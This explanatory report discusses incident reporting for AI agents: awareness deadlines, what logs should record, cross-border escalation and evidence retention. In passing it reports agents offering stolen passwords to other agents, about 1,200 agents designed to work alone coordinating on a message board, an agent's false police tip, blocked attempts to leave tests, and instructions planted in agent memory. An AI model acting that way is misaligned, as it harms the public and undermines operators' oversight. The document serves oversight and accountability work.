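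The question of awareness arises again when an agent reports an incident to its operator. If an agent tells its operator at 3 a.m. that another agent has just offered it stolen passwords, a rule has to specify whether the operator is aware from that moment or only after an employee reads the message. Companies have a reason to switch such reports off if the deadline starts when the message is sent, and to leave them unread if it starts when an employee reads them. A fixed period for reviewing automated alerts, such as two working days, would avoid both problems.

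### What a report should contain

Existing reporting forms collect little information about how an agent came to act as it did. Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts to propose a list of what to record when someone compromises an agent's security. They say their description of the agent could also be used when the agent caused the incident, as in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

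Much of their list sets what the designers intended against what happened:

| Subject | By design | During the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | What the agent could do without approval | What it did without approval |
| Tools | Which tools it could use | Which tools it called, with what inputs and results |
| Group of agents | Which agents should take part, and in what role | Which agents took part, and what they did |

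The difference between the columns is often the incident. For example, OpenAI designed each agent to work alone, but the record showed about 1,200 of them on a message board.

The list includes three things that Ezell and colleagues do not. The first is everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, because an attacker may plant a false instruction there weeks before it takes effect. The second is the chain of delegation, meaning who gave the task to whom and with whose permissions. The third is all messages between agents and the protocols they used. In the glove case, these entries would show whether the practice's agent or a sub-agent agreed to the order, and on whose account.

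Even long logs can be useless if they record events at the wrong level of detail. An entry showing that an agent clicked at certain coordinates on a web page means little unless the log also shows that the "approve" button was there. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be compulsory. A short first report could reasonably require the model version, the tools used, the outside systems contacted and the chain of delegation, and leave the rest for later.

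The US practices are mostly about preserving evidence. National Law Review's summary lists model weights, versions saved during training, test environments, network logs, and actions that the system rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. The rejected actions matter most for near misses, since a blocked attempt may leave no other trace. Logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant and inaccessible to the agents. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a model from the same family might repeat or accept the same errors.

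MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering an update to SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs, that would cover events in a model's life and forensic evidence. One practical reason for such work, according to Japan AISI, a government safety institute, is that an organisation that can't see why its AI system acted may not know how far an incident has spread, and may then shut down far more than it needs to.

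### Incidents that cross borders

Good logs in one country don't ensure that anyone notices an incident that crosses into another. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten real or alleged cases. Five needed international coordination, two needed an alert and three needed neither. They also found four features of current rules that cause authorities to miss incidents.

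Some rules require a report only after harm is confirmed. But the developer may see the dangerous action while the harm occurs in another country, outside its systems, so neither side has enough information to report. The Medicare case, which involved an American company and an Australian agency, came close to this. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, for a short list of events that includes stolen model weights and a developer's loss of control. The World Health Organization similarly requires immediate escalation of even a single case of smallpox.

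Other rules assess each incident separately, so an authority that sees only the cases in its own country may find all of them too small to report. Some thresholds also can't be tested against a developer's data as written. A company can't search its logs for "infringement of fundamental rights" until someone has translated the phrase into observable events. EU rules for financial firms instead use measurable criteria, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or effects in at least two member states.

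The last problem is harm with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Harm of this kind is always present and international, so the condition for cross-border reporting would be met either all the time or never. Gomez and colleagues propose reporting abnormal changes instead. For agents, a developer that normally records 40 blocked attempts to leave a test per million runs might have to report if that rate tripled. But setting a normal rate requires data from several developers, and most of that data is private.

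The preprint's sample of ten cases is small, and the people who designed its criteria also judged the results. The preprint describes California's provision on stolen model weights as covering property damage, but the enacted text requires death or injury. Correcting this error strengthens its argument about confirmed harm. Data shared by developers would not be enough in any case, because one of the ten cases, a Russian influence campaign, came to light through intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors rather than AI companies' logs.

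### How long to keep the evidence

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short for an attack that builds slowly, and that the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. Six months would also have been too short for Anthropic's January break-in, which took about seven months to come to light.

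Commercial retention periods can be much shorter. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to store nothing. Anthropic evidently kept its own test transcripts for longer, but a 30-day limit would have erased the record of the false police tip on 17 August, six weeks before anyone found it.

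The main argument against keeping everything is privacy. If the dental practice's agent can see the appointment book, a complete log of its work is also a list of patients, and each extra month of logs increases the amount of data that could be stolen. EU data-protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Storage also costs money. At 1 megabyte per session, 200,000 sessions a day would fill about 36 terabytes in six months, which is cheap for a large company to store, but screenshots could easily make the total 50 times as large.

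Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation, with longer periods for risky tasks such as spending money. But a company won't extend the period for an incident it hasn't noticed. It could instead keep a minimal record of times, agent IDs, tools used, outside systems contacted and actions refused for a year, and delete the full content after two months unless something had raised an alarm. The minimal record would have been enough to find the January break-in but not to explain it.

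Trade secrecy is easier to protect, because a company can preserve evidence without handing it over. Investigators can examine a model on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection. The contents of the report need more care. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could provoke an incident just to force a company to disclose confidential information, and that fear of exposing such information has led to too little reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. For reports that others will read, they recommend broad categories over free text. This protects companies and patients, but the categories don't record why an agent acted.

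Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, may also limit what an authority can read. National Law Review notes that the US practices don't mention privilege, and advises companies to have counsel direct investigations where appropriate. In US law, privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an authority could still obtain the logs, but perhaps not the internal report that explains them.
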